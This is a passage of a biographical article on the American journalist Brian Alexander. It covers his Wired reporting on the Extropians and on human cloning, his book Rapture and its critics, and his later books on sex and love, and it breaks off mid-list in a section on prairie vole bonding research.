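# Brian Alexander: a journalist's career from Rapture to The Mayor

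## Early career and Wired reporting on Extropians and cloning, 1995–2001

Brian R. Alexander (born 15 June 1959) is an American journalist and author from Lancaster, Ohio. His subjects have ranged from rain forests and biotechnology to sex, the brain chemistry of love and the economic decline of American towns. Around the turn of the century he covered biotechnology as a contributing editor of *Wired*, a technology magazine based in San Francisco. The reference entry *Alexander, Brian 1959-* lists two other posts: contributing editor of *Glamour* and author of "Sexploration", an online column for msnbc.com. His books are:

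- *Green Cathedrals: A Wayward Traveler in the Rain Forest* (1995)
- *Rapture: How Biotech Became the New Religion* (2003)
- *America Unzipped: In Search of Sex and Satisfaction* (2008)
- *The Chemistry Between Us: Love, Sex, and the Science of Attraction* (2012), with the neuroscientist Larry Young
- *Glass House: The 1% Economy and the Shattering of the All-American Town* (2017)
- *The Hospital: Life, Death, and Dollars in a Small American Town* (2021)
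- *The Mayor* (2026), on a poor city's struggle to restore its government

He also helped to edit an anthology of travel writing about Greece, which came out in 2000.

### Green Cathedrals

Alexander's first book grew out of magazine articles. He visited seven rain forests, in Malaysia, Guatemala, Dominica, New Zealand, Alaska, Panama and Brazil. He admitted that the idea came from watching Tarzan and Jungle Jim on television as a boy in the Midwest, and he still half expected to find a place where life would be "reduced to its essentials, written in sharp contrasts", a line Kirkus Reviews quoted.

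The rain forests disappointed Alexander. Publishers Weekly (1995), in its review of *Green Cathedrals*, reported that he thought they were miserable places to live and that he had found 32 organisations working to save the Petén forest in Guatemala. In New Zealand, a Maori woman in an Elvis T-shirt asked him to take her to Memphis. He also came across cholera, dysentery, luxury hotels, Guatemalan insurgents and missionaries looking for converts. Nancy Moeckel, who reviewed the book for *Library Journal*, credited him with removing "some of the First World romantic notions of a rain forest".

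Critics agreed about the book's manner but not about whether it succeeded. Publishers Weekly called it "fresh and disquieting", while Kirkus Reviews found it "frustratingly superficial", too chatty to take seriously, and not all that unromantic, since Alexander ended up enchanted. *Jungle Cruise*, Gregory McNamee's review for the *Tucson Weekly*, is the most specific. McNamee liked Alexander's honesty about his discomfort, his annoyance with the locals, and the durian fruit that nearly made him retch. But Alexander's joking made the book less accurate. He wrote that after the Second World War the polite Malaysians simply asked Britain to go home, and McNamee pointed out that this left out a war in which thousands of people died. McNamee called the whole book aimless.

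McNamee did admire the pages on the forests' self-appointed defenders, whom Alexander likened to "weeping religious seers". Alexander described freelance eco-warriors and development advisers carrying their Jackson Browne collections from one tiny town to the next, where foreign cash made each of them "the biggest man in town". He again compared a secular cause to a religion in his reporting on life extension and in the subtitle of *Rapture* (2003), though a single earlier phrase is thin evidence that the idea already preoccupied him.

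### Transhumanism and the Extropians

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. In a history of the idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) traced the word to the biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed it in 1957 as a name for the belief that the human species as a whole can transcend itself. Life extension is the attempt to slow or reverse ageing so that people live far longer. In another essay, Bostrom called the normal human lifespan of seven or eight decades "paltry".

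The Extropians were a largely Californian transhumanist group, active from the late 1980s into the 2000s and organised around Max More's Extropy Institute. Their name came from "extropy", meant as the opposite of entropy. When McClellan (1995) profiled them in *The Tomorrow People* for the London *Observer*, they had about 360 paid-up members and another 500 or so people on their mailing list. The institute was an upstairs office in More's apartment in Marina del Rey. More, born Max O'Connor in Bristol, had moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. He and his friends combined free-market economics with cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and "uploading", the transfer of a mind to a computer.

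McClellan treated much of this as comedy. He described a special handshake that ended in a leap towards the stars, which the living-room ceiling blocked. But he also said that researchers in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas. Alexander's first big story on the group, nearly five years later, started from that overlap.

### "Don't Die, Stay Pretty"

The occasion was Extro 4, the Extropy Institute's fourth conference, held at the University of California, Berkeley, on 7 and 8 August 1999. Its subject was biomedicine and life extension, and More had worked to attract scientists who were not Extropians. His early notice, *Extro 4/Biotech Futures* (1999), listed speakers from "outside the familiar Extropian circle", including Judith Campisi, Cynthia Kenyon and Calvin Harley. Campisi studied ageing and cancer at the national laboratory in Berkeley. Kenyon, of the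 University of California, San Francisco, had lengthened the lives of laboratory worms. Harley was chief scientist of Geron, a company working on stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue, and on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the protective ends of chromosomes.

The second half of the programme was to have sessions on the philosophical, legal, artistic and psychological sides of longer lives, according to *Extro 4*, an update of 18 July (More, 1999). The science-fiction writers Vernor Vinge and Greg Bear were to speak, a patent lawyer was to discuss the ownership of genes, and More was to give the Saturday evening address, on the desirability of "amending the human constitution".

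Alexander's report, "Don't Die, Stay Pretty", appeared in the January 2000 issue of *Wired*, which reached readers in mid-December 1999. Members of the Extropians' mailing list discussed it for about a week, and their posts preserve much of the report. In *MEDIA: WIRED covers EXTRO4*, Greg Burch (1999), a vice president of the Extropy Institute, told the list that the conference was the centrepiece of the article. He was delighted with the whole issue, titled "The Future Gets Fun Again". Natasha Vita-More (1999), in *MEDIA: Wired Features Article*, listed the people in the article as herself, More, Campisi, Harley, Kenyon, Gregory Stock, William Haseltine of Human Genome Sciences, and an Extropian named Robert Bradbury. Vita-More was an artist who treated the human body as her future medium. *Wired* had printed a full-page picture of her face opposite one of Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman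 who lived to 122.

According to Burch, the article opened with Bradbury putting what Burch called "energetic" questions to a panel of scientists. Robert Owen (1999) copied part of the scene for the list. Bradbury warned the panel about their opponents: "human naturalists" who thought it nonhuman to live 200 years, "religious deathists" who held the key to the Pearly Gates, the limits-to-growth camp, and "bureaucratic fearmongers like the Social Security Administration". Alexander introduced the Extropians as "techno-believers with boundless faith in science's power" and wrote that Bradbury addressed the panellists "as fellow warriors in a crusade". Owen found none of this objectionable.

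One member complained that the article made Extropians sound like "clueless loonies" and remembered the phrase "overzealous amateurs". Max More (1999), also going from memory, replied that he thought the words were "life extension zealots", which struck him as not too far from the truth. He conceded that Alexander had tried to cast the group as amateurs, but wondered whether that included the gerontologist Roy Walford. Alexander began by contrasting excitable laymen with sober researchers and then, as More read it, showed that the research was heading where the laymen had said it would, which would make the mockery at the start a set-up.

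A passage that Vita-More quoted supports what he said. Alexander reasoned that if stem cells will grow to fit the shape of any frame, people could have bodies "never seen on any creature before", and he presented this as fulfilling her idea of the body as canvas. According to More, Alexander had interviewed her for an hour and a half. Vita-More called the piece well written and said she could not imagine a better compliment than being put in the company of Calment.

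The article portrayed Bradbury least favorably, but he took it well. He agreed with More that it conveyed the science well, and wrote, "I'll fess up to being a zealot if it will help" (Bradbury, 1999). He had emailed Alexander to say that he was not as inept as the article made him look, but he thought that news stories need their "bad boys" and that a reputation for wanting things to go faster might attract older people with money to spend on the problem.

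More's only serious complaint was that, apart from the passage on Vita-More, Alexander had used only the Saturday morning sessions and ignored the philosophy and the law. Bradbury reasonably suggested that Alexander had a deadline and might not have stayed for the whole conference, and that the Extropians had not yet put their philosophical and legal arguments into a form a reporter could use, whereas Vita-More had clear visions that writers could grasp. Whatever the reason, the article introduced readers to Extropians who believed things about science but left out those who spent a weekend arguing over gene patents and whether anyone ought to live for centuries.

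The sharpest criticism came from members who thought Alexander too cautious. The article carried a feature called "Immortality Reality Check", which, as Dan Fabulich (1999) quoted it, sorted expert opinion into three camps, "Forget It, Could Be, and Can Do", and estimated the chances for readers of different ages. In a second post, Fabulich called the figures laughable. Alexander had written that some of his 30-year-old readers might live to see 2100, and Fabulich was outraged that only some of them would reach seventy. His arithmetic was wrong, because a person aged 30 in 2000 would be 130 in 2100, which made the forecast very optimistic by ordinary standards. His explanation of why scientists talk about immortality only for later generations was more plausible. He said that people who promise it soon don't get grants, a point he credited to the article.

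John Novak (1999) found a real fault in the article's graphic. It gave people turning 40 in 2000 a total lifespan of 135 years, but people turning 30 only 130. It also contradicted the main text, in which no effective limit on lifespan remained by 2099. Novak disliked *Wired* and resented paying five dollars for what he saw as mostly advertising, so his praise for the rest of the article is more convincing than Vita-More's. He said the article was considerably better without the graphic and covered telomeres, gene therapy, stem cells and artificial organs in a fairly small space.

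The argument about dates led More to warn members against dogma. In *Enthusiasm and reason* (1999) he defended having told members who seemed sure they would never die that such certainty was "where extropian thinking ends and dogma begins". He said he had faced the fact that he might really and finally die. More, the group's founder, raised this concern in the same week that members were reading Alexander on their boundless faith. His warning shows more self-awareness than the phrases from *Wired* suggest, but members chose those phrases to quote or dispute, and the full article may have been kinder.

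### The cloning cover story

Thirteen months later Alexander had another *Wired* cover, on human cloning. To clone an animal, scientists remove the DNA from an egg cell and replace it with DNA from a body cell of the donor, the animal they want to copy. If the egg then develops, it becomes an embryo with the same genes as the donor. Reproductive cloning creates such an embryo so that a child can be born. In *human reproductive cloning*, Susan Dentzer told viewers of the PBS *NewsHour* that the child would be a later-born identical twin of the donor. Therapeutic cloning creates a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells matched to a patient, and extracting the cells destroys the embryo.

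Reproductive cloning and cloning for medical research both begin with creating an embryo, which made the politics difficult. Biotechnology companies wanted Congress to ban reproductive cloning and leave research cloning alone. Richard Doerflinger of the National Conference of Catholic Bishops told the Los Angeles Times, in *Lawmakers Propose Human Cloning Ban, Alien Order Notwithstanding*, that such a law would create "a class of embryos that it is a crime not to kill".

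The February 2001 story was titled "You Again: Someone Will Clone a Human in the Next 12 Months". The transhumanist writer George Dvorsky (2004) claimed in *Do You Believe in Science?*, a warm review of *Rapture*, that the article "spawned congressional investigations" and prompted a contest among would-be cloners. He offered no evidence for either claim, and the second is easier to test.

In early 2001, two groups were competing to clone a child: the Raelians and a consortium led by two fertility specialists, Panos Zavos of Kentucky and Severino Antinori of Rome. The Raelians were a religious movement whose founder, Claude Vorilhon, a former journalist and racing driver, said he had met an extraterrestrial in 1973. They had been pursuing human cloning for years. When their company, Clonaid, was only 14 months old, its scientific director, the chemist Brigitte Boisselier, told Discover for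 *A Clone of One's Own* to expect a human clone in two years. In February 1998, the cloning activist Randolfe Wicker told a House subcommittee that the Raelians were offering to clone people for $200,000.

The timing is tighter for Zavos and Antinori, who announced their plan in early 2001. If *Wired* kept to the previous year's schedule, the February issue was on sale by then or soon after. That would leave very little time for the article to have prompted their consortium, and none for it to have prompted the Raelians.

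The Center for Genetics and Society's *Late 2000 - Early 2001* lists three cover stories on human cloning in February 2001: Alexander's, Margaret Talbot's "Lab of the Human Clones" in *The New York Times Magazine* on the 4th, and Nancy Gibbs's "Human Cloning Is Closer Than You Think" in *Time* on the 19th. A writer for *The American Prospect* picked Talbot's article as the possible spark for a new public debate.

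The House Energy and Commerce Committee's subcommittee on oversight and investigations held its hearing on 28 March. The official abstract, *Issues Raised by Human Cloning Research* (2001), lists sixteen witnesses, and Alexander is not among them. Zavos, Boisselier and Vorilhon testified. Zavos called his plan "therapeutic cloning", although he meant to produce babies. Thomas Okarma, Geron's head, replied that in most animals no more than 3 to 5 per cent of attempts succeeded, and Rudolf Jaenisch of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology doubted that a single normal clone existed.

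The lawmakers who called the hearing and the journalists who covered it did not cite *Wired* among the reasons for it. James Greenwood, who chaired the hearing, began with *Brave New World* and with Dolly, the sheep that Scottish scientists had cloned a few years earlier, according to Kim Coghill of BioWorld. He then said that no federal law clearly prohibited human cloning with private money. Representative Cliff Stearns (2001) also started with Dolly in his written statement, then mentioned "the infamous Dr. Seed", an earlier would-be cloner, and the bills on the subject that he had introduced in the two previous Congresses. Representative Bobby Rush (2001) mentioned only Dolly. The committee's chairman, Billy Tauzin, spoke of "these announced experiments", as the Women's Congressional Policy Institute noted in *Subcommittee Examines Human Cloning*. Dentzer told her viewers that the announcements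 by Zavos and the Raelians had sparked the hearing, and Rick Weiss (2001) noted in *Scientists Testify on Human Cloning Plans*, in *The Washington Post*, that both had publicised their intentions months before.

Two documents give Dvorsky's claim some support. On the day of the hearing, the FDA (2001) sent letters asserting its authority over human cloning, citing "a number of recent reports in the media" as its reason for writing. It named none of the reports, but the *Wired* cover story could have been one of them. In written testimony, Wicker (2001), who had returned as a witness, praised "Wired Magazine's exceptional cover story by Brian Alexander" as almost the only coverage that had not ignored the hype and attempted fraud of the Raelians. He also published the statement in GayToday, with a picture of the cover.

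Wicker had his own reasons for saying so. He wanted human cloning to go ahead, trusted Zavos, and thought the Raelians were bringing the cause into disrepute, so an article that was hard on them suited him. He did not credit Alexander with the hearing, and said Congress was holding it because everyone knew that human cloning was going to happen. His testimony shows that the article reached the committee's files and that an informed partisan thought it better than its rivals. Dvorsky seems to have mistaken a coincidence of dates for cause and effect, though an aide may have read *Wired* in January and suggested a hearing.

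Congress also influenced the press. A reporter looking back in Nieman Reports observed that journalists usually wait for a peer-reviewed paper before treating a scientific claim as news. The would-be cloners got around this, the reporter wrote, because official bodies, the House first among them, gave them a platform. On 31 July the House passed a ban on human cloning by 265 votes to 162 (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

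The deadline for the prediction on the *Wired* cover passed in February 2002 without a cloned child. That December, the Raelians announced one without proof, and CNN interviewed Alexander about it in *Interview With Brian Alexander* (2002). The anchor held up the *Wired* cover and dated it to "last February", though it was nearly two years old.

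## Rapture and its account of biotechnology as a faith, 2003–2004

Ten months after the CNN interview, Basic Books published *Rapture: How Biotech Became the New Religion*. The book traces how the hope that biology could perfect the human body and defeat death spread over eighty years from a few writers and eccentrics to laboratories and boardrooms. In evangelical Christianity, the rapture is the moment when Christ gathers up the faithful. In its review, Publishers Weekly interpreted the biotechnological version as the moment when people gain full control over their own biology.

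### From Haldane to the biotech boom

Alexander's history begins in earnest with J. B. S. Haldane, a British biologist who read his paper *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* to a Cambridge society in 1923. Haldane foresaw in vitro fertilisation, gene therapy and hormone treatment. Alexander calls him "The Prophet" and admires his ambition as much as his forecasts. In a line that Dvorsky quoted, Alexander calls Haldane a hero "because he gave biology power" by telling young biologists to throw off old assumptions and aim high.

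Over the following decades, people outside the laboratories built a culture around that ambition. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher from Michigan, launched the cryonics movement in the 1960s. The futurist FM-2030, born Fereidoun Esfandiary, renamed himself after the year in which he would turn 100. Max More and Natasha Vita-More, whom Alexander had written about after Extro 4, came later. These enthusiasts worked out what people might do with scientists' discoveries and how to win others over. Alexander found them funny. In his first paragraph, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle concedes that dunking your dead body in liquid nitrogen "like a Krispy Kreme into a cup of Kona" has side effects.

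Alexander then describes the "biomania" that drew venture capitalists' money into companies such as Genentech. One of his best characters is Wallace Steinberg, an investor and former pharmaceutical executive whose fund backed both Human Genome Sciences and the institute that Craig Venter ran before he founded Celera Genomics. Marvin Olasky retold Steinberg's story in *Birth of the biotech religion*, a round-up of six books for the Christian magazine *WORLD*. Steinberg meant to become "the gene Rockefeller", bring his companies at least a billion dollars in sales, and literally live forever. He died in 1995 at 61, perhaps by choking on his false teeth.

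According to Alexander, by the late 1990s the scientists and the enthusiasts had begun to attend the same conferences and hope for the same things. The sequencing of the human genome and new findings about ageing made it respectable for researchers to talk openly about greatly extending human life.

Sources outside the book support this. "New Leases on Life", an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, covered a conference of the Society of Regenerative Medicine in about 2002. William Haseltine, the head of Human Genome Sciences, gave the keynote, and the speakers included Gregory Stock, who had also appeared in Alexander's article on Extro 4. In the same year, Haseltine gave an interview about human immortality to *Life Extension Magazine*, whose publisher sells supplements to people who want to live longer.

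It is harder to show that the enthusiasts influenced the science. Dvorsky would have liked to think they did, but he described "two independent camps" that eventually converged. Gene splicing and stem cells came out of ordinary molecular biology, and a scientist may speak to life extensionists because they are willing to listen. Alexander's evidence that the two groups shared a mood is stronger than his evidence that they shared a programme.

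### Haseltine, West and Venter

Haseltine, a former Harvard professor, is the book's main figure. The publisher's description of the hardcover, reprinted on Goodreads, presents him as "a high priest of the new biotech religion" and the father of regenerative medicine.

Regenerative medicine tries to repair the body with the substances and cells that built it. Haseltine told the conference that its goal was "to repair and restore our bodies to normal youthful function". He had explained the reasoning in 2001, in a passage that Montandon and Malvido (2023) quote in *Regenerative Medicine and Surgery, a Millenary Quest*. He reasoned that every adult was once a single cell, and that each cell keeps a latent ability to become a whole body. A doctor who knew the right signals could therefore get the body to rebuild its worn-out parts.

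In December 2003, two months after *Rapture* came out, Haseltine (2003) described four kinds of treatment in *Regenerative Medicine*, an essay for the Brookings Institution:

- **Human proteins and genes as drugs.** Diabetics already took human insulin made by gene splicing.
- **Cells and tissues grown outside the body.** Burn patients already received artificial skin.
- **Embryonic stem cells.** These can become any of the body's more than 200 types of cell. Their use might depend on therapeutic cloning, and Haseltine said that this kind of medicine did not yet exist.
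- **New materials.** Engineers would build devices to atomic precision that could fuse with the body, and some might improve memory.

His own company worked on the first kind. Its researchers collected messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell makes when it is using that gene, and turned it into a more stable form called cDNA. They compared healthy and diseased tissues to see which genes were active in each, then made the corresponding proteins and tested them as drugs. One of these proteins, repifermin, stimulated the growth of new skin, and the company was testing it on leg ulcers and sores caused by chemotherapy. Another, BLyS, raised antibody levels in the blood, and the company hoped to give it to patients who made too few antibodies.

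Haseltine cautioned that gene therapy might be many years from wide use and that no single drug would treat every aspect of ageing. But in the same essay he moved from leg ulcers to medicines that "may very well be able to check the changes of aging", and then to implants that would surpass the body's natural abilities. His shift from drug executive to something like an Extropian is gradual and hard to locate, which supports Alexander's claim that little separated the scientific elite from the dreamers.

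In March 2002 Haseltine also asked the U.S. government to redirect $1.5 billion a year to regenerative medicine. National Journal, in *Fiscal Solvency, and Immortality Too* (2002), summarized the promised benefits as cures for dread diseases, a sound Social Security fund, much lower Medicare spending and "a down payment on youthful immortality for all".

Michael West suits the religious theme even better, because he had been a creationist before he became a biologist. In the 1960s Leonard Hayflick had found that human cells in a dish divide only about fifty times and then degenerate. West founded Geron in 1992, and the company tried to lift this limit through its work on telomerase. He later ran Advanced Cell Technology in Massachusetts, which pursued therapeutic cloning. At the conference that *Reason* covered, Robert Lanza, one of the company's scientists, said it had transplanted cloned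 tissue into cows without immune rejection. In 2001 the company had announced the first cloned human embryos, though none grew beyond six cells.

Impatient with the publicly funded Human Genome Project, Venter set up Celera and promised to sequence human DNA faster. Haseltine and others expected to find treatments in the sequence, though it was not a treatment itself.

### What Alexander meant by a religion

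Alexander calls the believers bio-utopians, people who expect biotechnology to solve most human problems. In a January 2004 interview with US News, quoted in the reference entry *Alexander, Brian 1959- (Brian Robert Alexander)*, he said they shared "a deep-seated belief in the power of science and technology" to improve lives and were mostly optimists.

That description is mild for a book with "religion" in its subtitle. Alexander said the same belief was common among people he would not call bio-utopians, including some of the book's scientists. Most doctors probably hold some version of it.

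The book's stronger argument concerns death. Alexander asks what a person who believes in neither God nor heaven should do when facing "the darkness of the grave", a phrase he takes from the anthropologist James Frazer. Richard Cutler, a scientist at the National Institute on Aging, gave him an answer: "If you are not religious, then you see biotech as a hope." The alternative, Cutler said, was to sit in a French café feeling depressed and drinking absinthe. On this view, biotechnology resembles a religion because it consoles people who know they will die.

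The bioethicist Leigh Turner developed the idea in *Biotechnology as religion* (2004), a commentary in *Nature Biotechnology*. He credited Alexander with exploring the "prophets, disciples and spiritual creed of biotech". Turner argued that older faiths put eternal life in another world, whereas biotechnology's enthusiasts expect it in this one. He was more worried than Alexander. He thought the belief led people to buy expensive anti-ageing products that did not work, and raised false hopes in patients and their families.

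Others had made the comparison before 2003. Turner traced it to the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin, who had studied the habit of calling the genome the "Book of Life" and the "Holy Grail" in the 1990s. *The New York Times* headlined its December 2001 profile of Haseltine "Apostle of Regenerative Medicine," as the Foresight Institute noted in *Haseltine*. Alexander added lengthy reporting on the comparison, with named people and their histories.

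One obvious objection to comparing biotechnology to a faith is that its promises, unlike the promise of heaven, can be tested. A drug can fail a trial in public, and its maker then has to drop it. Alexander seems to have seen this difference, because he kept checking the promises against results. He wrote that in the debate over embryonic stem cells there had been "very little evidence" that the cells would provide the advertised miracles, at least for the time being, and that some developmental biologists were predicting a backlash. He also did not expect biotechnology to bring salvation if it succeeded. He wrote that a thousand years from now "people will still hate each other", and people of 520 will wish they felt as good as they did at 350.

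### The bio-Luddites

*Rapture* calls the opponents of biotechnology "bio-Luddites", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The publisher's text for the paperback, reproduced by the bookseller Better Read, describes them as "a strange coalition of conservative Republicans, the Christian right, and the Greens" and says their opposition was helping to unite the bio-utopians. The cloning debate in Congress had already shown how much these opponents and their reasons could differ.

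Transhumanists called their opponents "bio-Luddites". *The Politics of Transhumanism*, an essay sympathetic to the movement, calls the bio-Luddites its "opposites", and James Hughes attacked them under that name in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). A reporter who adopts one side's insult for the other gives up some impartiality. Readers disagreed about how much this mattered. Marie D. Jones (2003), in her review *Rapture*, wrote that the book also gave the arguments of the Greens and conservatives, and that she swung between fascination and disgust at the scientists' arrogance. A Goodreads reader found Alexander's treatment of the bio-Luddites entertaining only as a polemic and thought he did not take bioethics seriously.

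The Greens found the religious comparison useful. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, reposted all of Turner's commentary in *Biotechnology as religion* (2004). It was delighted that a biotechnology journal had called for debunkers and sceptics.

### What the reviewers wanted

Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep, reviewed *Rapture* for *Times Higher Education* in *Stars and prizes of the regeneration game* (2004). He called the book "racy and readable" and praised its explanation of how a field becomes fashionable: someone makes a new observation, other groups rush to join in, and money follows. He supported research that would modestly extend healthy life, but called the quest for immortality, which he took to be the book's unifying theme, "plain silly". He also thought freezing the dead was pointless, because cells start to degenerate within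 minutes of death and nobody knew how to store even a small piece of tissue, let alone a head.

Wilmut was optimistic too. At the conference that *Reason* covered, he had said he would be surprised if stem cell treatments for neurological disorders were "as many as five years away". The first patient to receive cells grown from human embryonic stem cells was treated in 2010. Forecasts like this one, from a man with no interest in living forever, are perhaps better evidence of a general faith in biotechnology than anything the cryonicists said.

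Dvorsky wanted recognition for transhumanism and mostly found it in the book. He called it required reading for transhumanists and was pleased that Alexander did not sneer from "the cynical cheap seats". The life-extension blog Fight Aging!, in *Rapture Reviewed*, had been recommending the book for some time. But Dvorsky thought the years before 1900 deserved a whole chapter instead of several hurried pages, with room for Enlightenment thinkers such as Condorcet. He also objected that the book left out the World Transhumanist Association, which tried to promote enhancement within progressive democratic politics. Without it, he thought, readers would take the free-market Extropians for the whole movement.

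Dvorsky also complained that the book ignores Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who combined religious ideals with materialism and whose writing had introduced many transhumanists to their outlook. The omission weakens Alexander's argument, because Teilhard would have been strong evidence for presenting biotechnology as a religion. Alexander did include the occultist Helena Blavatsky, according to another Goodreads reader.

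Olasky found the book useful because it was funny. He sorted the six books in his round-up into two that promoted the new gospel, two that questioned its "rationality and honesty", and two that opposed it on ethical grounds. He put *Rapture* in the second pair, as an amusing tour of an industry with its share of con men. He quoted its gloomiest passages on stem cells and said little about the scientific achievements that Wilmut and Dvorsky took seriously. He also tied the title to the Singularity, a predicted moment when computer minds would link up in a new world consciousness. *Publishers Weekly* explained the title as a reference to human control over biology, which fits a book about biotechnology better.

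*Publishers Weekly* came closest to describing a book that both Dvorsky and Olasky could like, finding Alexander sympathetic to his subjects but working "in shades of gray". David Pitt of *Booklist* called the book "alternately spooky, silly, and scintillating".

The bioethicist Carl Elliott made the most searching criticism of the book in The American Prospect (2003). He liked its wicked humour and compared it to *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's comic account of an earlier generation of enthusiasts. But he found Haseltine "too serious to play the comic role he has been assigned", unlike Regis's scientists, who built rockets in their garages. Elliott thought Alexander had therefore filled out the book with fringe figures, such as the Raelians' founder and John Sperling, a billionaire who paid university biologists to clone his dog.

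Elliott reviewed *Rapture* alongside Stephen Hall's *Merchants of Immortality*, and the comparison shows that a comic treatment can miss how companies behave. In 1999 Geron's Thomas Okarma flatly denied that the company was funding attempts to clone a human embryo. Reporters for *The Wall Street Journal* later showed that it had been. Hall also asked West about the ethicists he had recruited for Advanced Cell Technology, and West replied that their verdict "all depends on who you pick". Elliott saw a danger in companies choosing who would judge them, whether or not anyone believed in immortality.

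The paperback of October 2004 had a new subtitle, *A Raucous Tour of Cloning, Transhumanism, and the New Era of Immortality*, which dropped the word "religion" and added "transhumanism". Publishers often choose subtitles, so the change may reflect what Basic Books thought would sell more than any change in Alexander's view. Still, a general publisher now expected bookshop customers to recognise the word "transhumanism", or at least to be curious about it.

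### What became of the companies

Haseltine ran Human Genome Sciences until 2004, according to LittleSis' *William A. Haseltine*, and GlaxoSmithKline bought the company in 2012. Repifermin never reached the market. The company's best-known drug, Benlysta, treats lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the patient's own tissues. It blocks BLyS, the protein that Haseltine had hoped to give to patients. Searching the genome for drugs did produce a valuable medicine, but it restrains the immune system and does not restore youth. Haseltine now heads ACCESS Health International.

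Geron also reversed course. It began the first trial of embryonic stem cells in patients in 2010 and ended it a year later. It now sells Rytelo, a blood cancer drug that blocks telomerase. This enzyme was once expected to keep healthy cells young, but cancer cells use it to keep dividing. In November 2026 the company reported its fourth consecutive quarter of growth and was preparing to sell the drug in Germany (Williams, *Geron Targets Germany Launch and Deals as RYTELO Sales Grow*, 2026). A month earlier it had stopped a late-stage trial of the drug in myelofibrosis, a bone marrow cancer. Independent monitors thought the drug was unlikely to help those patients live longer (OncLive, *Phase 3 IMpactMF Trial Evaluating Imetelstat in R/R Myelofibrosis Is Discontinued*, 2026). West's other company, Advanced Cell Technology, became Ocata Therapeutics, and the Japanese drug maker Astellas bought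 it in 2016.

Venter went into the longevity business after *Rapture* appeared. He first turned to synthetic biology, and in 2010 his team made the first bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome. By 2017 he had raised $300 million for a new company, Human Longevity, which hoped to use genetic data to "cheat death for years, or even decades" (Genetic Literacy Project, *Decoding death*, 2017). A month before he died in April 2026, aged 79, he spoke to *Scientific American* about the absurdity of wanting to live forever. *Craig Venter* (Bryner, 2026) quotes his advice to anyone who wanted immortality: "do something meaningful while you're alive". In August 2026 Human Longevity was offering to sequence anyone's genome for $599 (Human Longevity, 2026).

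## Books on sex and love, and a return to biotechnology, 2005–2017

For most of the decade after *Rapture*, Alexander wrote about health, sex and love. At *Glamour* he reported on medicine as something people shop for. "How Far Would You Go To Have a Baby?", which he reported with Wendy Naugle, won third place in the Association of Health Care Journalists' 2005 contest. They wrote about infertile couples who flew to countries such as India, where in vitro fertilisation cost about a quarter of what it did in America, where the price was more than $12,000 an attempt.

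### "New Lies About Women's Health"

A year later, Alexander's article "New Lies About Women's Health" ran in *Glamour*'s May 2006 issue. It accused the Bush administration of resisting emergency contraception and spreading false information about condoms, abortion and sexually transmitted disease, according to ScienceBlog's *Glamour Magazine Joins the War Against the War on Science*. One of his sources, a Dr Shaber, ran women's health services for Kaiser Permanente in northern California. The blog post *Science still under attack* (2006) quoted her as saying she had stopped sending patients to government websites and fact sheets. The article also dealt with the influence on doctors' advice to patients of the Christian right, which Alexander had described in *Rapture* as one part of an odd coalition against biotechnology.

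The article won a Maggie Award, which Planned Parenthood gives for coverage of reproductive health (Planned Parenthood, 2007). Alexander's publishers say he was also "recognized" by the more prestigious John Bartlow Martin Awards, which Northwestern University's journalism school gives for public interest magazine writing. That recognition was most likely for the same article. Another biography says he was nominated in 2007, and neither account says he won.

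"Recognized" is the safer word because it covers both a nomination and a lower placing. AAN's *John Bartlow Martin Second Place Goes to Westword Writer* (2004) shows that the school named a second place as well as a winner in 2004. The winning article that year had appeared the previous August. If the school kept to that timetable, the 2007 award went to work from 2006, and "New Lies" fits both the year and the description. This is an inference from dates, and he may have been honoured for something else.

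### America Unzipped

Alexander was also writing "Sexploration", a column about sex for msnbc.com. It led to a six-part online series, "America Unzipped", which drew more than a million viewers a month, according to Penguin Random House's *Brian Alexander*. He expanded the series into the book *America Unzipped* (2008).

He reported the book in person, as he had his work on the rain forests. He took a job in a sex superstore, acted as sidekick to a sex consultant, interviewed people who practised bondage or had fetishes, and met the makers of pornography and sex toys. *Alexander, Brian 1959- (Brian Robert Alexander)* quotes Janet Ingraham Dwyer's review in *Library Journal*, which praised "his willingness to go where his research leads him (short of participation)". The remark commends his reporting but does not show that she accepted his conclusion.

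Alexander concluded that unconventional sex had become ordinary. He told the interviewer Bob Andelman that "many, many more Americans like me, average folks, are out there experimenting". He added that once business people from Ivy League universities were getting involved, "it's far past the way it used to be".

His method suited the commercial argument better. A reporter who works on the shop floor and meets manufacturers can see that an industry has become respectable, but not how many Americans are experimenting, because every customer he meets has already decided to. Estimating that number would have required a random sample, including people who stay at home and find the subject embarrassing.

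Debby Herbenick and colleagues published such a survey in 2017, covering about 2,000 American adults. At least 30 per cent had tried spanking, and at least 20 per cent had tied someone up or been tied up. Fewer than 8 per cent had ever gone to a sex party or a bondage party. Alexander seems to have been roughly right about what average people would try in private, though few took part in the organised scene. But the survey came nine years after the book, and the best-selling bondage novel *Fifty Shades of Grey* came out in between, so the figures may make his account look more accurate than it was when he wrote it.

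### The Chemistry Between Us

Alexander worked on his next book with Larry Young, a neuroscientist at Emory University in Atlanta who studied how brain chemistry shapes social behaviour. Young was best known for studying the prairie vole, a small rodent of the American Midwest. Prairie voles form lasting pairs that share a nest and raise their young together, although either partner may occasionally mate with an outsider. Their close relatives, the meadow vole and the montane vole, generally don't form pairs, so biologists can compare similar animals with very different mating behaviour.

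Researchers measure a pair bond with the partner preference test. They house a male and a female together for some hours, then put one of them in a cage with three connected chambers. They tether its partner in one chamber and a stranger in another, and let the test animal move freely. Over three hours, they record how long it huddles against each. A bonded animal spends much more of that time with its partner.

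Two experiments from the early 1990s, before Young entered the field, gave the work its direction. Both concerned hormones that also act as signals in the brain:

- **Oxytocin in females.** The brain releases oxytocin during birth, nursing and sex. Jessie Williams and colleagues (1994) housed females with males for six hours without mating, which is normally too short a time for a bond to form. Females that received oxytocin directly into the brain came to prefer their companion anyway. A drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor, the protein through which the hormone acts on a cell, cancelled the effect.
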